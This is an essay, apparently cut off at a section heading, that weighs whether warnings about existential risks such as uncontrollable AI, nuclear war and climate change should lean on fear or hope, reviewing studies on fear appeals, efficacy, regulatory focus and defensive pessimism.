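# Hope and fear in talking about existential risk, and whether one conversation can hold both

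## The problem of speaking to both audiences

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future possibilities. Examples include a nuclear war that causes a global winter and an AI system that its makers cannot control. People who warn the public about such risks have argued for about forty years over how much hope to offer. Some think people act only when they are properly frightened, while others think frightened people give up. A more pessimistic view is that each camp is right about different listeners, so any message will fail with part of the audience.

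A speaker might give a mixed audience forty minutes on the case that AI companies are on course to build something that will kill everyone, then ten minutes on an international treaty that could stop them. One listener might leave convinced of the danger but unable to think of anything she could do that would matter. Another might also be convinced of the danger but find the treaty proposal naive, because he has watched governments fail to agree on much easier things.

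The two listeners are invented, but their reactions are real. In November 2025 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI), spoke with Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025). Hagens said that people can organise against a bad candidate in an election but don't seem to have agency on this issue. He also mentioned that some of his staff had sobbed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares replied to the point about agency with what he called a message of hope. He said that avoiding nuclear war must have looked hopeless in 1945 or 1952 to anyone who knew the history of nations and their weapons, yet humanity avoided it. About ten minutes later he said that the bottleneck was people understanding the danger. Hagens disagreed.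 He thought a company head who understood everything would still carry on, because he could never be sure that his rivals had stopped. Hagens had voiced both the woman's complaint and something close to the man's, which is some reason not to assume that they belong to two kinds of people.

### Terms

*Framing* is choosing which side of the same facts to present. A speaker can describe one estimate as a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a 90 per cent chance of survival.

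A *fear appeal* tries to move people by describing a threat to them or to what they care about. Helen Caldicott, an Australian physician and the best-known speaker of the 1980s movement against nuclear weapons, made one by asking her audiences to close their eyes while she poured air-gun pellets into a metal garbage can. The sound let them compare the world's arsenals with the bombs of the Second World War. A *hope appeal* describes a good outcome and a way to reach it. Soares makes one when he explains that very few factories can produce the chips for advanced AI, so governments could track the chips and forbid their use in building smarter systems.

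A *mixed message* appeals to both fear and hope, and such messages are more common than the dispute would suggest. *Caldicott scorns apathy; supports Mondale* (Ertelt, 1984), a student newspaper article, describes one example, a talk Caldicott gave in Oregon. The talk included the pellets, a billion deaths in the first half hour and the nuclear winter. She also told the crowd that they lived in a true democracy, that the coming election gave them a chance to change the world, and which candidate to work for.

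The same blurring appears in experiments. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) compared three groups of Americans, who were given a fear article, a hope article or a mixed one, with a control group, 1,200 people in all. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could lead to catastrophe, through bad actors or loss of control. The fear article stuck to the risks, while the hope article took a more optimistic view of them. But the hope article still described danger, and it is difficult to see how it could have avoided this, since a message about extinction has to mention extinction. In practice, such messages differ in their proportions of hope and fear.

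*Efficacy* is the belief that a response would work (response efficacy), that I can carry it out (self-efficacy), or that we can do it together (collective efficacy). Someone may think that a treaty on chips would prevent disaster and know how to write to her representative, but still doubt that enough other people will write. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarises the standard account of fear appeals, in which people who feel threatened are more likely to protect themselves if they feel able to act, and may deny or avoid the message if they feel helpless.

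The woman in the lecture hall is experiencing *demoralisation* rather than denial. She still believes in the danger, but has lost the will to act because action seems pointless. The man's complaint is *perceived unrealism*, a listener's judgement that a message does not describe the world as it is. Listeners can judge a frightening message this way as easily as a hopeful one. Hope can also fail by producing *complacency*, where people do nothing because things seem likely to go well without them.

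### The two-audience argument

Campaigners usually make the claim loosely, saying that some people need a scare and others need something to look forward to. The version below is a tidier reconstruction. A *fear-motivated listener* acts mainly to avert a danger, and a *hope-motivated listener* acts mainly because a good outcome seems reachable.

1. Some listeners are fear-motivated and others are hope-motivated.
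2. A message in which danger dominates demoralises the hope-motivated listeners.
3. A message in which hope dominates strikes the fear-motivated listeners as unrealistic.
4. A message that combines danger and hope loses the effect of each.
5. A speaker usually cannot address the two groups separately.

So any single message loses one of the groups.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about combining. If a mixed message kept its effect on both groups, the speaker could use one and there would be no problem. If mixing destroyed both effects, the mixed message would lose both groups, so the conclusion should strictly read "at least one".

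A weaker version of the claim, that mixing dilutes each effect without destroying it, is easier to believe, but then the argument against mixing mostly fails. Suppose a room holds fifty listeners of each kind, and a message made for one kind moves thirty of them and nobody else. A mixed message that keeps a fraction *r* of each effect moves 30*r* people in each group, or 60*r* in total, which is more than thirty when *r* is above one half. The numbers are made up, and the groups need not be equal in size, but the example shows how much mixing must weaken each effect before a speaker should give up on it.

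The list of messages is also incomplete. A talk could appeal to anger or duty, or just give information, and the premises don't cover how either group would respond.

Each of the premises has at least anecdotal support. Grist, an environmental magazine, notes that a run of scary climate articles may move one reader to protest and make another shut down. It is hardly in doubt that people react differently, but this doesn't mean that they come in two kinds. Renee Lertzman, who studies the psychology of environmental news, rejects the division outright in Sierra Club's *How Can We Talk About Global Warming?* She thinks communicators should resist the idea that people respond only to good news or only to bad, and should say openly that things are very bad and that people are working on remarkable solutions.

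Some people also report feeling demoralised. After interviewing Yudkowsky, one host of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless told the other, half joking, that he was still dealing with it and would need some help. We can't tell from his remark whether he later gave up or took action.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has good reason to want people to believe hopeful claims about AI. Yet in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the promise of AI curing cancer is now more of a cliché than an inspiration, and that most people find it deceptive. He attributes this to a lack of trust in companies, governments and the technology industry. If he's right, hope may sound unrealistic because of who is speaking, and this reaction may not be particular to listeners motivated by fear.

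Anthropic's television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" also supports the claim that mixing hope and fear fails. It opened on a burning house, then showed a crowd under facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while voices asked whether anyone could trust AI. Fast Company's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* describes a shift in the questions about halfway through. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, wrote that he had thought the advertisement was satire. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that a dystopian future stuck with general viewers, but she offers no data on this.

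Her article is more useful on why a chief executive speaking in public can't address each audience separately. She says Amodei's public warnings reassured engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who took them as a sign of diligence, but the same warnings may be turning ordinary users against the company.

The dispute has recurred in one movement after another. Caldicott told her Oregon audience in 1984 that "if you do nothing after I speak, the world will probably die", while others in her movement had begun to complain that speeches like hers left listeners numb. Climate campaigners have had the same argument each time a bleak article spreads, at least since David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth" in 2017. One side says the public is not scared enough, and the other asks for more about solutions. Among those who warn about AI, *Defeatism as disempowerment*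 argues for language that builds collective action instead of preventing it. Soares, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, wants the danger stated plainly and reports that critics accuse him of dodging a tradeoff between honesty and effectiveness.

### Three aims

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "works". A speaker may want to change what people believe about a risk, win their support for a policy, or get them to do something. A message can change people's beliefs without getting them to act.

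A talk that Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 shows how differently newcomers and self-described experts can respond to the same event. Soares made the case for extinction risk from AI for about thirteen minutes, then had a longer conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and the event ended with audience questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after. Around 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the fifteen who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two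 lowered it. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Even at face value, the figures measure only belief and priority. Kestin and Soares did not ask anyone what they meant to do next. The woman from the lecture hall who went home in despair would have counted as a success on every question.

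Support for a policy does not simply follow from belief in the danger either. In the experiment with 1,200 Americans, the fear article raised readers' estimate of the danger most, but the hope article raised support for regulation most. The fear article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, so it matters which policy the speaker wants.

It also matters whose support a message wins, because passing a law depends more on legislators than on crowds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that American politicians of both parties responded to a series of AI warnings in September 2026 by talking about guardrails, a kill switch and a ban on superintelligence. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a vocal advocate of beating China in the AI race, called the risks frightening. These are statements from a single week, and they don't show how the politicians would vote.

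Action is the hardest of the three to get, as campaigners have long known. Caldicott complained in Oregon that 80 per cent of Americans said they backed a verifiable freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers, but that there was no freeze because they were not committed to it. Joshua Ettinger, then a doctoral student at Oxford, showed 500 Americans hopeful or frightening climate videos. According to Grist, the videos produced the intended feelings but did not affect people's willingness to change their behaviour or join in activism. On AI, CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a think tank's paper on mobilising the public, concludes that messages built around existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation.

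"Action" can also mean preparing to survive a nuclear war rather than trying to prevent it. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* compares the average citizen with both the antinuclear activist and the survivalist. The survivalist has clearly taken in the danger and acted on it, but those preparations don't help a campaign to prevent war.

How much it matters to lose a group depends on the speaker's aim, which the two-audience argument leaves unspecified. A demoralised listener by definition still believes in the danger, and she may well tell a pollster that she favours a treaty, but she no longer gives her time or money. A campaign that needs only a handful of senators might tolerate that loss, but it could ruin one that needs people in the street. The effect on the man who found the ending naive is less clear. If he rejects only the treaty, he still believes in the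 danger and the speaker loses his support for that policy. But if he decides that someone who talks like that about governments is probably unreliable about AI as well, he also stops believing in the danger.

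## Whether people divide into hope-motivated and fear-motivated

The first premise of the two-audience argument is that fear motivates some listeners and hope motivates others. A speaker has to choose between the two groups only if a listener's motive is fairly stable and matters so much that the wrong message loses her. It isn't enough that people react differently to the same talk.

An audience can seem divided between hope and fear for several reasons. Listeners may differ in a trait, meaning a lasting disposition to respond to danger or to promise. They may differ in a passing state, because one has just watched a documentary about Hiroshima and another has just come from a wedding. Or they may want the same things but disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, or how likely anyone is to prevent it. Only a difference in traits would mean the audience contains two kinds of people. A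 state can change during the talk, and evidence is more useful than a change of tone when people disagree about the odds.

### Promotion and prevention

The theory closest to the premise is regulatory focus theory, which the psychologist Tory Higgins set out in 1997. People with a *promotion focus* attend to whether good outcomes are present or absent, while people with a *prevention focus* attend to whether bad ones are. Either focus can be a lasting disposition, but researchers can also induce one temporarily with a short task. The theory predicts that a message will persuade better when its emphasis fits the listener's focus.

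This division is close to the one between hope and fear, but not quite the same. In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) distinguish four ways to frame the same advice. They also describe a second theory, reinforcement sensitivity theory, that groups the four differently. Under this theory, some people are alert to rewards and escapes from punishment, while others are alert to punishments and missed rewards. The table applies both theories to a treaty on AI chips.

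| Frame | What a speaker might say | Who should respond, on Higgins's theory | Who should respond, on reinforcement sensitivity theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | With a treaty, we get safe AI that cures diseases | Promotion-focused | Reward-sensitive |
| Non-gain | Without a treaty, we never get those cures | Promotion-focused | Punishment-sensitive |
| Loss | Without a treaty, AI may kill everyone | Prevention-focused | Punishment-sensitive |
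| Non-loss | With a treaty, we stop that from happening | Prevention-focused | Reward-sensitive |

Most hopeful talk about existential risk belongs in the bottom row. Soares's examples, the nuclear war that never came and the controls on chips, are both about avoiding a disaster. If Higgins is right, this should appeal to prevention-focused listeners, who are also the most likely to respond to the warning. A speaker could frighten these listeners and then offer them the treaty. Reinforcement sensitivity theory instead implies that the warning and the treaty suit different people, which is much closer to what the two-audience argument assumes. So someone can accept that people differ in what they attend to and still doubt that they divide into hope-motivated and fear-motivated groups.

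### What a matching message gains

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues also measured how much it helps to fit a message to a listener's motives. They pooled 702 experiments from before 2019 that compared a matched message with some other message, with about 206,000 participants in total. Besides promotion and prevention, the motives included political values, cultural values and people's reasons for volunteering. Matching improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of *r* = .20, where 0 means the match made no difference and 1 means it fully determined the response. That is about 4 per cent of the variation in how people responded. It is still a good result for persuasion research, where other ways of tailoring a message usually average less than .10.

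The odds ratio is more useful to a speaker. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues put it at 2.08, which means a matched message roughly doubles the odds of persuading someone. If a room again has fifty listeners of each kind, and a message moves thirty of the fifty it suits, the odds for that group are 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 2.08 gives odds of about 0.72 to 1 for the other fifty, so the same message would move about twenty-one of them. The two-audience argument holds only if that number is close to zero.

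A defender could reply that the average includes many mild mismatches, while a hopeful ending irritates a fear-motivated listener. The evidence partly supports this. When the comparison message directly conflicted with people's motives, the advantage of matching rose to *r* = .30. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025) reports two experiments on American adults and finds that a mismatched message can reduce persuasion. But even at *r* = .30, by the same arithmetic, about sixteen of the other fifty are still persuaded. And the clearest cases of conflict involve politics, such as a conservative reading an appeal to liberal values. A worried person probably wouldn't find talk of a treaty as alien as that.

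These are averages, but for most outcomes a new result would probably fall in a range from −.20 or lower to above .50, so in a particular case matching might do nothing, backfire or work very well. Nearly two thirds of the experiments used students. Short messages and single exposures produced larger effects than long or repeated ones, which suggests that matching would help less in a fifty-minute lecture. The benefit also shrank over time.

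The experiments also bear on whether the motive is a trait or a state. Matching had an effect size of .17 when researchers measured a motive people already had, and .22 when they induced one. Matching gains and losses to some characteristic of the person, which fits the premise best, had an effect size of .15. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues suggest that a person's disposition when she reads the message may differ from her usual one. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in other ways.

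If that is the explanation, a speaker can supply the cue. Some researchers have done this by including themes of safety or growth in a message, which made readers more receptive to what followed. A lecturer could spend ten minutes on what her listeners want to protect, then present the treaty as a way to protect it. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, but it suggests that speakers partly shape the motivations they are trying to match.

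### Defensive pessimism

The best case that a fear-motivated type exists comes from people who use worry to motivate themselves. In the 1980s, the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor called this strategy *defensive pessimism*. For example, a student who expects to fail an exam goes through everything that might go wrong and revises harder as a result. Telling her that she will be fine takes away the worry that gets her to work.

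*The Upside of Climate Pessimism*, an opinion article in the science magazine Undark, describes a 2008 experiment in which defensive pessimists solved word puzzles. They did rather badly after imagining that things would go well, and much better on average after imagining that they would go badly. In another study, researchers followed university students for more than four years. The defensive pessimists had higher self-esteem than other anxious students and eventually became almost as confident as the optimists. As the premise predicts, a cheerful message seems to make these people do worse.

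Preparing for a word puzzle is very different from thinking about nuclear war, though. The student can fix most of what she imagines going wrong, while someone who imagines an arms treaty failing ends up with a list of things that other people control, and she may be unable to do anything about them. Undark acknowledges that there are no data on how defensive pessimists deal with collective problems such as climate change. It suggests that they may respond well to clear information about a threat if it comes with guidance on what they can do. That guidance provides efficacy, which is also half of a hope appeal. Even listeners who best fit the description of fear-motivated probably don't want a talk only about danger.

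### Hope and doubt in the same person

If people divided into two kinds, those with more hope should have less doubt. Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, tested something close to this with two national surveys of Americans from 2013. In the first, they asked people who accepted that the world was warming what gave them hope that it could be reduced, and what made them doubt it. Of those who answered the question about hope, 17 per cent said they had none. The most common reasons for hope were that other people were making an effort (16 per cent) or becoming more aware (15 per cent). The most common doubt, at 25 per cent, was that people didn't care enough. One respondent wrote that "people just don't want to change", while another was hopeful because "people are trying more".

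They turned these answers into statements for the second survey and asked 1,310 people how far they agreed. The analysis produced two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt:

- *Constructive hope* is the belief that people will solve the problem, for example that humanity will rise to the occasion.
- *False hope* is the belief that nobody needs to worry, because nature, God or technology will take care of it.
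- *Constructive doubt* is the suspicion that people won't do enough, for example because most are unwilling to act.
- *Fatalistic doubt* is the belief that nothing can be done, because humans can't fight Mother Nature or because it is already too late.

Respondents also rated their support for six climate policies. They then said how likely they would be to take each of fourteen political actions, such as signing a petition, if someone they liked and respected asked them to.

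Constructive hope and constructive doubt both went with more policy support and more willingness to act. The correlations were between .16 and .22 for constructive hope. For constructive doubt, they were .20 with policy support and .14 with willingness to act. False hope and fatalistic doubt went with less of both, with correlations between −.30 and −.44. These two beliefs were also strongly correlated with each other, at .64. This makes sense, even though one is a form of hope and the other of doubt, because both leave the outcome to something other than people.

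Marlon and colleagues were surprised by how weakly constructive hope and constructive doubt were related, so one person can evidently hold both. People who held both seemed the most ready to act, since hope was more strongly linked to political intentions among people with more doubt, though this pattern did not appear for policy support. Brittany Bloodhart, one of the researchers, told Undark that the serious climate activists she knows have a little hope but are mostly pessimistic, though she stressed that this was a personal observation.

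The survey can't show that either belief causes action. Joining a campaign may itself make people hopeful, because of the others they meet there, or doubtful, because few people turn up. The survey measures action by whether people say they would act if a friend asked, and its doubt scales were not very reliable. Some of the negative correlations are also partly due to the wording of the questions, because anyone who agrees that "we don't need to worry about global warming" has almost said already that they won't sign a petition. The fatalistic doubt scale combines people who think humans can't control the climate with people who think we have missed our chance, and only the second belief sounds like demoralisation.

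In their introduction, Marlon and colleagues describe interviews from a climate march that show how quickly these feelings can change. Some marchers were hopeful. Others said they had no hope until they arrived and saw how many people felt as they did. A survey earlier that day would have put them in a different group. A third group had no hope at all and marched out of duty, so they were neither hope-motivated nor fear-motivated.

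Feeling both hope and fear seems to be normal, at least about climate change. Mackay, Klas and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change*, asked 299 Australians what made them fearful and hopeful about it. They report that 232 people felt both, though their other figures (11 not fearful, 33 not hopeful and 6 neither) would give 261. Either number is more than three quarters of the sample. Sometimes a person's fear and hope even had the same source, described from opposite sides. The true share may be lower, because the wording of the questions encouraged people to report both feelings and the sample leaned left and was already concerned. Feeling both also doesn't show that both would get someone to act. But a speaker who assumes that her fearful and hopeful listeners are different people is probably wrong about most of them.

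### Temperament and commitment

Perhaps people divide by their values or personality rather than by the feelings they report. In *Code red for humanity or time for broad collective action* (2022), political scientists in Montreal looked for such a division among 308 supporters of Canadian environmental organisations. They sorted them into four groups by how engaged and how radical they were, then showed them either a negative or a positive message about the climate and offered them something specific to do. They expected the negative message to work better because, according to one hypothesis, people who have already started to act can cope with fear, knowing that they can do something about the problem.

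In the Canadian experiment, the negative message could be less mobilising than the positive one, even with fairly committed people. But the same paper describes five earlier experiments in Washington, in which a negative email got more supporters of a local environmental group to sign a petition than a positive one did. Both audiences were committed environmentalists, so a speaker evidently can't choose between the messages on the basis of commitment alone. The Canadian experiment took place during the pandemic, when people may have had enough bad news. Its sample was also small for a comparison of four groups, and only 9 per cent of those invited had joined the original survey.

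Depression may not be a better guide to who responds to hope or fear, although one might expect frightening messages to be least helpful to people who already find it hard to act. For *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people*, Kaya, Hawkins and McCabe (2025) interviewed 27 British students, 11 of whom had high scores for depression symptoms. Those 11 were more pessimistic about stopping climate change, yet some of them wanted more fear in climate messages, while some of the other students wanted more hope. One student with a high score argued that a hopeful message would suggest things were already improving, so people would feel less need to change. A student with a lower score said that if she tried hard and saw only bad news, she would wonder why she kept trying. Some students in both groups favoured a balance.

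This is the reverse of the simple prediction, but 27 interviews are too few to establish a pattern. Also, Kaya and colleagues asked about the best ways to make people care and act, so a student could recommend fear for everyone else without being moved by it herself. The pessimistic group reported taking part in more environmental activities, 44 per cent on average against 33. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the pessimistic students had given up.

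The evidence on temperament and attitudes to AI comes from a survey of 402 American adults by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, reported in Hedrih (2026), *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. The survey included a short personality test, scales for loneliness, self-esteem and social skill, and questions about AI. Most people disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier and more neurotic people had a more negative view of AI's effects on society. More agreeable people, those with better social skills and those who knew more about technology had a more positive view.

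Temperament therefore seems to have some connection with how people see AI. But the survey is from June 2023, and opinions may have changed since. Some participants had also just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. More importantly, the statement about a takeover combines an emotion with a forecast. A lonely person may agree with it because she worries more about everything or because she thinks a takeover is more likely. Either way, we still wouldn't know which kind of message would get her to act.

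### Motive and estimated odds

Suppose Ruth and Omar both think there is a 40 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and that a treaty would cut it to 20. Ruth is fear-motivated and thinks mostly about stopping the catastrophe. Omar is hope-motivated and thinks about the century we might have if we avoided it. A speaker can tell Ruth that the treaty would halve the danger, and tell Omar that it would raise our chance of a good future from 60 per cent to 80. These statements frame the same numbers differently, so neither listener has to accept anything he or she disbelieves.

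Suppose that Lena and Karl are both fear-motivated. Lena has the same estimates as Ruth. Karl agrees about the 40 per cent, but he expects governments to cheat, so he thinks the treaty would lower it only to 39. Changing the tone in which the treaty is described would not persuade Karl. He needs a reason to think that governments could catch cheats, such as the fact that only a few factories can make the chips. If he instead put the chance of catastrophe without the treaty at 1 per cent, he would need to hear the argument about AI from the beginning.

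Karl cares about how much acting together would reduce the chance of catastrophe. Call that chance *p* if people do nothing and *q* if enough of them act. Acting together is then worth *p* − *q*, multiplied by however much is at stake. The complacent listener thinks that *p* is close to zero, while the fatalist thinks that *q* is as high as *p*. Both therefore see almost no value in acting and do nothing, whether they fear the catastrophe or hope for the future beyond it.

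The same subtraction could explain the American survey. Constructive doubt is roughly the belief that *p* is high, because people aren't doing enough as things stand, and constructive hope is roughly the belief that *q* could be low. Someone needs both beliefs to see a large gap between *p* and *q*, which would explain why hope was more strongly associated with political intentions among the doubters. Marlon and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the results for policy support count against it, because the same pattern should have appeared there and didn't.

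A speaker addressing the general public probably meets pairs like Lena and Karl more often than pairs like Ruth and Omar. The woman in the lecture hall seemed to be motivated by hope and the man by fear, but from what we know about them, their motives could be the same. Her helplessness and his distrust of governments are different doubts about *q*. Hagens's disagreement with Soares about company heads was also about the odds.

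This is a judgement rather than a finding, because none of the studies above measured both people's motives and their estimated odds. The two may also be hard to separate. If temperament shapes forecasts, for which there is some evidence in the survey on AI, then Karl's 39 per cent may reflect a gloomy disposition that no facts about chip factories will change. A listener who is tired of a subject may also call it hopeless because that is easier than saying she is tired of it.

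Ruth and Omar are more likely to turn up together at a meeting of people who already campaign on the issue. Those people have heard the same arguments for years and may have arrived at similar odds, so the remaining difference between them could be what motivates them. With a less familiar audience, the speaker could ask how likely the catastrophe is if nothing changes, and how likely it is if the treaty passes, before deciding how much hope to offer. If two listeners give the same answers but only one is willing to help, it is reasonable to guess that their motives differ.

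## How fear leads to action or to demoralisation

The second premise of the two-audience argument is that a message dominated by danger demoralises listeners who are motivated by hope. These listeners may not be a separate kind of person, but the premise could still be true of anyone who needs some hope on the evening of the talk. It is therefore worth testing more broadly whether messages about danger make some people give up and, if so, under what conditions.

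Psychologists have tested frightening messages since at least 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach tried to persuade ninth graders to brush their teeth. A lecture that dwelt on oral cancer worked less well than a much milder one. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified. Some people stop paying attention, some become hostile to the speaker and reject her arguments, and others forget the message or play down the threat. Textbooks cited the experiment well into the 1970s as evidence that moderate fear persuades best. Later research gave that claim little support, and by the mid-1980s two reviews had concluded that scarier messages produced more change.

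### Witte's model

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model*, which explains how fear can succeed or fail in getting people to act. She built on an older theory in which frightened people try to control either the danger or their own fear. A smoker can control the danger by quitting, or control the fear by turning the packet over to hide the warning picture. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* credits Witte with bringing fear itself back into theories of fear appeals, after researchers had concentrated on what people think about a threat.

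The model has four steps:

1. The listener judges the threat, meaning how bad it would be (*severity*) and how likely it is to happen to her (*susceptibility*). If it seems trivial or remote, she loses interest and the rest of the message has no effect.
2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and looks for a way out. She judges whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out.
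3. If her sense of efficacy is stronger than her sense of threat, she tries to control the danger, usually by doing what the speaker recommends.
4. If the threat feels stronger, she tries to control her fear. She may deny the danger or avoid the subject. She may also resist the speaker for pushing her, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of warnings about alcohol, calls reactance.

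A more frightening message can make people do more if they think they can deal with the danger, and less if they think they can't.

Suppose a speaker tells the woman in the lecture hall that within ten years AI companies may build systems that nobody can control and that kill everyone. The threat could hardly be more severe, and she is as exposed to it as everyone else. If the talk ends there, she has to think of a response herself. She could stop using chatbots, which would make no difference, or write to the companies, which presumably know about the danger already. The model predicts that she will try to reduce her fear rather than the danger. Over dinner she might say that the speaker only wanted to sell books, and she will probably skip the next article on the subject.

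Now suppose the speaker spends his last ten minutes on a response. He explains that very few factories can make the chips, that governments could therefore enforce a treaty, and that a committee of legislators will vote next month on whether to back one. He gives the local member's phone number, says a call takes three minutes, and mentions that four hundred people in the district have already called. If she believes all this, the model predicts that she will call, and that she would be less likely to call if the first forty minutes had been milder.

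The man who has watched governments fail hears the same ten minutes but doesn't believe them, so he ends up roughly where the woman was after the first version. A speaker can include a solution in every talk and still leave many listeners without a sense of efficacy, because efficacy depends on what they believe.

Witte's model comes from health research and fits extinction risk somewhat awkwardly. A smoker who quits removes much of her own risk by herself, but the woman who calls her representative does not. Suppose again that a treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40 per cent to 20, and that her call makes the treaty more likely by one in ten million. The call then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 in 100 million. With eight billion lives at stake, that saves about 160 lives on average, which is a large effect for a three-minute call. But it won't make her feel any safer,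 because the danger looks the same afterwards. To feel that the call mattered, she has to see it as part of what thousands of people are doing. This is collective efficacy, which is not one of the two kinds of efficacy in the model.

### Demoralisation and similar states

The model also doesn't quite describe demoralisation. A listener who controls her fear by denial stops believing in the danger, or at least stops thinking about it, while a demoralised listener still believes in it.

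Demoralisation differs from strong fear, because frightened people usually want to do something, even if only to leave the room. Fear may turn into demoralisation if nothing they can think of seems to help, but it may also lead them to act, for example by making a phone call.

Grief is a response to loss, and people who are grieving can still do a great deal of work. A parent may mourn the future she expected her children to have and still go to meetings. Yudkowsky had more or less given up on humanity's survival by the time of MIRI's 2022 announcement, yet he kept writing and campaigning. Hagens's staff may have been grieving when they sobbed over Yudkowsky's book, but their sobbing doesn't show whether they did anything afterwards.

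Numbness is harder to tell apart from demoralisation, because in both cases the person takes no action. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, used the term *psychic numbing* for what happens to people who can't bear to confront nuclear terror. They may tell a pollster that the danger is real but feel very little about it, while a demoralised person may feel a lot. Some numbness is useful. Even Caldicott said that most of the time she didn't think about nuclear war. She sewed for her children and made cakes, and thought about the end of the world when she wrote or spoke about it.

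Complacency and demoralisation look the same from the outside, but they call for nearly opposite treatment. A speaker who mistakes a demoralised listener for a complacent one will try to frighten her, though she is already frightened enough.

### Experiments on fear appeals

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues published what they believed was the most comprehensive review of experiments on fear. They pooled 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a fear appeal with some other condition, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was *d* = 0.29, a bit under a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen person from the frightened group would score higher than one from the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time.

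The effect was larger when the message included a statement about efficacy, and when it presented the threat as severe and likely to affect the audience. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Albarracín said of fear appeals that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". If that is right, the second premise is doubtful, because a message that demoralises people has backfired.

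Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a very different conclusion two years earlier, that most experiments couldn't show whether fear needs efficacy. As one of them explains on the research blog Sciencer (2016), earlier reviews had not been strict enough about which studies to include. To answer the question, researchers have to vary the threat and the efficacy separately, so that some people get a lot of both, some little of either, and others only one. The three also required experiments to measure what people did, and only six studies qualified.

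In those six studies, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). When efficacy was low, a greater threat seemed to make behaviour worse, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Efficacy had a large effect on people who felt threatened (*d* = 0.71) and none on those who didn't, so telling unworried people that a problem is solvable may achieve very little.

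Public health organisations are similarly divided over fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because people who receive a message without an efficacy statement don't necessarily have low efficacy. Almost everyone knows how to brush their teeth or fasten a seat belt, and believes that it helps, so a warning about tooth decay can leave out the advice. Hardly anyone already has a response to extinction risk in mind, so a message that describes only the danger is probably closer to the low-efficacy condition in the six studies than to an ordinary fear appeal without advice.

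But six studies are very few, and a result that narrowly misses significance is weak evidence that fear backfires. A later meta-analysis also found no difference in effect between fear appeals that included information about self-efficacy and those that didn't. This is a problem for Witte's model, but it may matter less for a campaign against existential risk, where people rarely doubt that they could sign a petition but do doubt that it would make a difference.

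The average from 2015 could also hide some listeners who give up. If half the listeners improved by 0.70 and the other half got worse by 0.12, the average would still be 0.29. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions under which fear fails and found none that made it backfire. This is some evidence against a large demoralised group, but they could only compare conditions that the original researchers had recorded, and probably few of those researchers asked whether people needed hope.

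The evidence on behaviour is also weak, which matters because a demoralised listener may have the right attitude and do nothing about it. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and found no difference.

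Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti, two American communication researchers, pointed out a more basic problem in 1986. The typical experiment takes an audience that cares very little about something and tries to make it care more. Graphic pictures of house fires may persuade such people to buy smoke alarms, but someone in a burning house doesn't need the pictures. Experimenters can't ethically terrify anyone, and they aren't very good at scaring people either. One review had found a correlation of only 0.36 between how frightening a message was and how frightened its audience became. A few studies also suggested that mild messages worked as well as strong ones, or better, for people who were already anxious. The experiments may therefore be a fair guide to how newcomers respond to a warning, but a poor one to what happens to people who have been dreading the same disaster for years.

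### A frightening climate message in 63 countries

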